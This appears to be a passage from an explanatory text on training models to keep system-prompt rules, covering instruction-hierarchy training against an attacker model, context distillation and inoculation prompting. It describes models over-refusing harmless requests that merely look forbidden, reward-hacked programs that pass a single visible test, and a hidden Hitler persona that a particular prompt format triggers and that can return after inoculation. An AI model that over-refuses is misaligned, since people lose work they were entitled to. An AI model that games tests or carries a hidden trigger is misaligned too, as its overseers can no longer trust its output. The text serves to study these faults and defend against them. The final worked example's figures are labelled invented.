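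Mu and colleagues also tried classifier-free guidance, a form of contrastive decoding that compares the model's predictions with and without the system prompt. It improved the original Llama on most benchmarks but added little or nothing after DPO. The two methods may overlap, since DPO also contrasts answers that follow the prompt with answers that don't. A later method, *SyRuP* (2026), combines this kind of contrast with a trained reward that scores how well each candidate token fits the system prompt, again without changing the main model.

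The fine-tuned Llama still struggled when the system prompt contained a list of banned words, or when the conversation included many earlier examples of an unrelated task. In a separate test of commercial models, Mu and colleagues added up to 20 if-then rules to the prompt of a text adventure game, and every model's pass rate approached zero. GPT-4o wrote the training answers and judged the main benchmark, which could favour models that imitate it. Its verdicts matched the researchers' on 94% of 134 answers, so the bias is probably small.

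### Rewards for keeping the developer's rules

By 2026 OpenAI was using reinforcement learning for this purpose. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the wanted behaviour in terms of sets. Start with B₀, the set of all possible responses, and take the roles in order: system, developer, user, tool. If C_i is the set of responses that role i's instructions allow, then

B_i = B_{i−1} ∩ C_i if any response belongs to both sets, and B_i = B_{i−1} otherwise.

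If the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, no response satisfies both, so the user's instruction drops out.

Each training task has a simple rule that a short program can check, such as keeping a PIN secret. An attacker model writes a message meant to make the trained model break the rule, and revises it based on which attempts fail. The trained model receives a reward when its response keeps the rule. The tasks are easy apart from the conflicting instructions, so a low reward indicates that the model prioritized the wrong one.

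The training raised GPT-5-Mini's average over 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. On the benchmark by Mu and colleagues, its scores rose from 88% to 95% with distracting examples and from 82% to 89% on handwritten cases. People paid to break the rules succeeded on 36.2% of tasks before training and 11.7% after. But the model did not improve on conflicts between system and developer messages. Its win rate in ordinary chat against o1, an older OpenAI model, fell from 71% to 66%, and a score for user preference fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

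A model can earn this reward by refusing everything that mentions a password. Guo and colleagues therefore included harmless requests that look forbidden and gave no reward for refusing them. Leaving these requests out produced a worse model, which measuring only robustness would have missed. Average robustness rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but helpfulness on safety-related requests fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

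Later training can erase a model's ability to follow prompted rules. According to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which covers coding models, reinforcement learning makes a model forget system-prompt rules unless its training includes them explicitly. Over half of the tasks earned no reward because the model broke a rule before any of its code counted. The developers responded by adding rules to the system messages of coding tasks and training on examples that solved the task and followed the rules.

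### Context distillation

Context distillation trains a model to behave without a prompt as it previously behaved with one. The developer runs the original model, called the teacher, with the prompt, and trains a copy, called the student, to match it without the prompt. If θ₀ stands for the teacher's weights and θ for the student's, the loss for a request x and prompt s is

L(θ) = average over y and t of KL( p_θ₀(· | s, x, y_<t) ‖ p_θ(· | x, y_<t) ),

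where the teacher writes the response y and y_<t is the part of it before token t. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(v) log(P(v)/Q(v)), is summed over every possible next token v and is zero only when P and Q are identical.

Suppose that the prompted teacher starts its answer with "However" 80% of the time and the student does so 10% of the time. Treating all other words as one alternative, the divergence is

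0.8 ln(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.9) ≈ 1.36.

It falls to 0.09 when the student reaches 60% and to zero at 80%. The student therefore learns both the word and how often to use it.

Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). Their prompt made a plain language model act as an assistant by showing it 14 invented conversations. The prompt was 4,600 words long and probably filled more than two-thirds of the 8,192 tokens the model could read. Distillation worked better than fine-tuning on the prompt itself. Fine-tuning teaches a model to expect more text like the 14 conversations, whereas distillation teaches it to respond to new requests as if it had just read those conversations.

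In the original method, the teacher writes the responses, so the student is never trained to continue from its own mistakes. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the response without the prompt, and the prompted teacher supplies the target probabilities for each token. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) gives the losses for both methods, which differ only in which model writes the response. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also reverses the divergence to KL(student ‖ teacher), which penalises the student mainly for writing things the teacher would not.

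They distilled one system prompt for medical questions and another for recognising abusive text. The table gives the accuracy on 500 test questions.

| Model and task | No prompt | With prompt | Distilled, teacher writes | Distilled, student writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, medical | 68.4% | 72.2% | 75.2% | 76.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, medical | 59.4% | 66.4% | 71.0% | 76.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, medical | 46.4% | 52.6% | 58.5% | 62.3% |
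| Llama 3.1 8B, abuse | 70.7% | 75.3% | 77.2% | 79.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, abuse | 30.7% | 69.5% | 83.3% | 83.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, abuse | 69.1% | 72.7% | 77.0% | 78.1% |

The distilled models beat the prompted ones in every row, which imitation alone should not produce. One likely reason is that they were trained on requests from the same datasets as the test. Ye and colleagues also chose among about 25 saved versions by test accuracy in their mathematics and games experiments. If they did the same here, the distilled scores are somewhat too high. The student-written version led in five of six rows, but most gaps between the last two columns are within the margin of error, which is about four points for each score. That version also changed the direction of the divergence, so we can't tell from the table whether any improvement came from that change or from the student-written text.

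Distillation had less spillover onto other tasks when the student wrote the responses. When a 3-billion-parameter model was trained on its own responses to distill the prompt about abusive text, its accuracy on medical questions stayed near its starting level, about four points above that of the model trained on the teacher's responses. The teacher's weights should stay fixed, because the score on the medical task was 56.8% with a fixed teacher but 50.0% when the model being trained also served as its own teacher.

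On-policy distillation works badly for behaviour that the student almost never shows by itself. *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (2026) sorted problems by the student's initial accuracy. On-policy training did better than the original method where accuracy was above 60%, and much worse where it was low. This is probably because the teacher can raise the probability of a new behaviour's first word, but can correct the later steps only in responses that get that far. If one response in 1,000 gets that far, only 12% of batches of 128 responses will contain one.

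### How distillation copies a prompt's mistakes

The loss rewards agreement with the prompted teacher, whether or not the teacher is right. If a prompt contains a false statement, makes the model flatter users or changes answers that should have stayed the same, the student learns these faults too. Before any distillation, the model tested by Ye and colleagues answered 75.1% of mathematics problems correctly with no added context, but only 70.5% when the prompt contained its raw solutions to earlier problems. Distilling that prompt would have trained the model towards the lower score. Prompting with general lessons drawn from the same kind of solutions raised accuracy to 77.4%, and distilling those lessons raised it to 79.7%.

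Filtering the teacher's answers before training helps. Wallace and colleagues wanted to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo to treat instructions inside a text as data. They generated answers with an extra system message that told the model not to follow such instructions, used GPT-4 to find the answers that followed them anyway, and discarded those. They then trained the model on the remaining answers without the extra message. This kind of filter catches only the mistakes that the developer has thought to check for.

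### Inoculation prompting

The best available training examples sometimes have an unwanted trait. Expert reviews, for instance, might be accurate but insulting. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction such as "Be insulting" to every training example and removes it when the model is deployed. Training minimises −log p_θ(y | s⁻, x), where s⁻ is the added instruction, but users get answers from p_θ(y | x).

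Fine-tuning raises a token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. This suggests why including the instruction during training works. If the instruction raises the probability of insulting words from 1% to 95%, it reduces the push towards them from 0.99 to 0.05. The push towards accurate criticism stays about the same, because the instruction doesn't make accuracy more likely.

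Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested this by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics questions, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model both habits. When the training examples included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered general requests in English but still often used capitals. Inoculating against capitals instead produced Spanish answers in normal type. The separation was imperfect in GPT-4.1, where inoculating against Spanish also weakened the use of capitals. This did not happen in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B.

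The method also reduced emergent misalignment. The single instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly lowered the rate of misaligned answers after training on three datasets, including insecure code. A similar-looking instruction that mentioned code without saying it was flawed did not help.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, independently found the same effect in four other settings. In one, they trained a small model only on programs written to pass a single visible test and fail otherwise. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the model still wrote correct programs more often than before training.

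One suggested rule is to choose the instruction that most strongly produces the unwanted trait in the model before training. The correlation between how strongly an instruction produced the trait and how well it later worked was 0.57 in two settings, 0.69 in a third and 0.90 in a fourth. The rule fails when the model does not yet follow instructions, and it misses some effects of wording. In an experiment on sycophancy, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". Preliminary tests also suggested that the protection weakens with longer training.

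### When the unwanted trait returns

Inoculation may teach a model to show a trait only under certain prompts. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on data that gave it a hidden Hitler persona, which appeared when a question used an unusual format. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of answers to such questions. Training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" almost eliminated this in most runs, but restoring the instruction after training raised the rate to nearly 100%. Even the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought the persona back in a substantial share of answers.

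Another of their tests is relevant to the Grok incident of July 2025. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction about a malicious assistant, then gave it a system prompt nearly identical to two of the lines that xAI blamed. The model gave misaligned answers at an especially high rate, while the same prompt had no such effect on ordinary GPT-4.1. This fits the view that those lines did harm only in combination with something in Grok's weights. The test does not identify what that something was, and it used general questions instead of posts on X.

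Later work suggests that a prompt revives the trait because it resembles the inoculation prompt. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a prompt revives more of the trait when it puts the model into an internal state closer to the one the inoculation prompt produced. Similarity between the prompts' texts is a weaker predictor. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented word as the marker, and every tested system prompt containing that word increased misalignment.

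Training a model on its own answers can reduce the misalignment that appears when the inoculation prompt is restored. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, then tested it with the inoculation prompt restored. It gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time when another model had written the training examples, and 11.6% when GPT-4.1 had written them. Training on self-written examples also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B. Anthropic has used inoculation when training its production models with reinforcement learning, which also uses the model's own answers.

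*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) studies a further step, similar to context distillation in reverse. The inoculated model answers without the instruction, then is trained to give the same answers with it. With or without this step, a developer who inoculates a model should test it with the original instruction, with its opposite, and with ordinary system prompts that share some of its words.

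### A worked example

Suppose a developer wants a chatbot to take a candid tone with users who ask for an opinion on their work. The developer starts with the instruction from the section on system prompts, which tells the model to open with the most serious problem. After testing the instruction, the developer distils it into the model, using a frozen copy that receives the instruction as the teacher. The training requests are mostly weak business plans. The original model already criticises 15% of these without the instruction, so the student can learn from its own responses.

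The table gives invented results for 400 new requests of each kind.

| Request and measured behaviour | Original, no prompt | Original, with prompt | Distilled, no prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak plan: opens with the main problem | 15% | 90% | 86% |
| Correct proof: invents a fault | 2% | 6% | 7% |
| Strengths only: criticises anyway | 3% | 5% | 14% |
| Unrelated request: opens with criticism | 0% | 1% | 5% |

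Distillation kept the tone on weak plans. The drop from 90% to 86% is within the margin of error for the difference, about 4.5 points.

The invented faults come from the prompt, which had already raised their rate from 2% to 6%, and the student model was then trained to reproduce them. The developer should improve the prompt and test it again before repeating the distillation.

The prompted teacher handled the requests in the last two rows well, so the student's errors there have a different cause. The training set had so few of these requests that the student could match the teacher by criticising almost everything. The remedy is to add requests for strengths, recipes, letters and code to the training set, with the prompted teacher's probabilities as the target.

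The model's developer can also test whether the distilled model still follows system prompts written by other developers who build on it. For example, a tutoring company's system prompt might tell the chatbot to encourage beginners before correcting them. If the model opens with criticism anyway, distillation has made the tone too strong for a prompt to override. The model's developer can then add training examples in which a system prompt asks for a gentler tone and the answer uses one.
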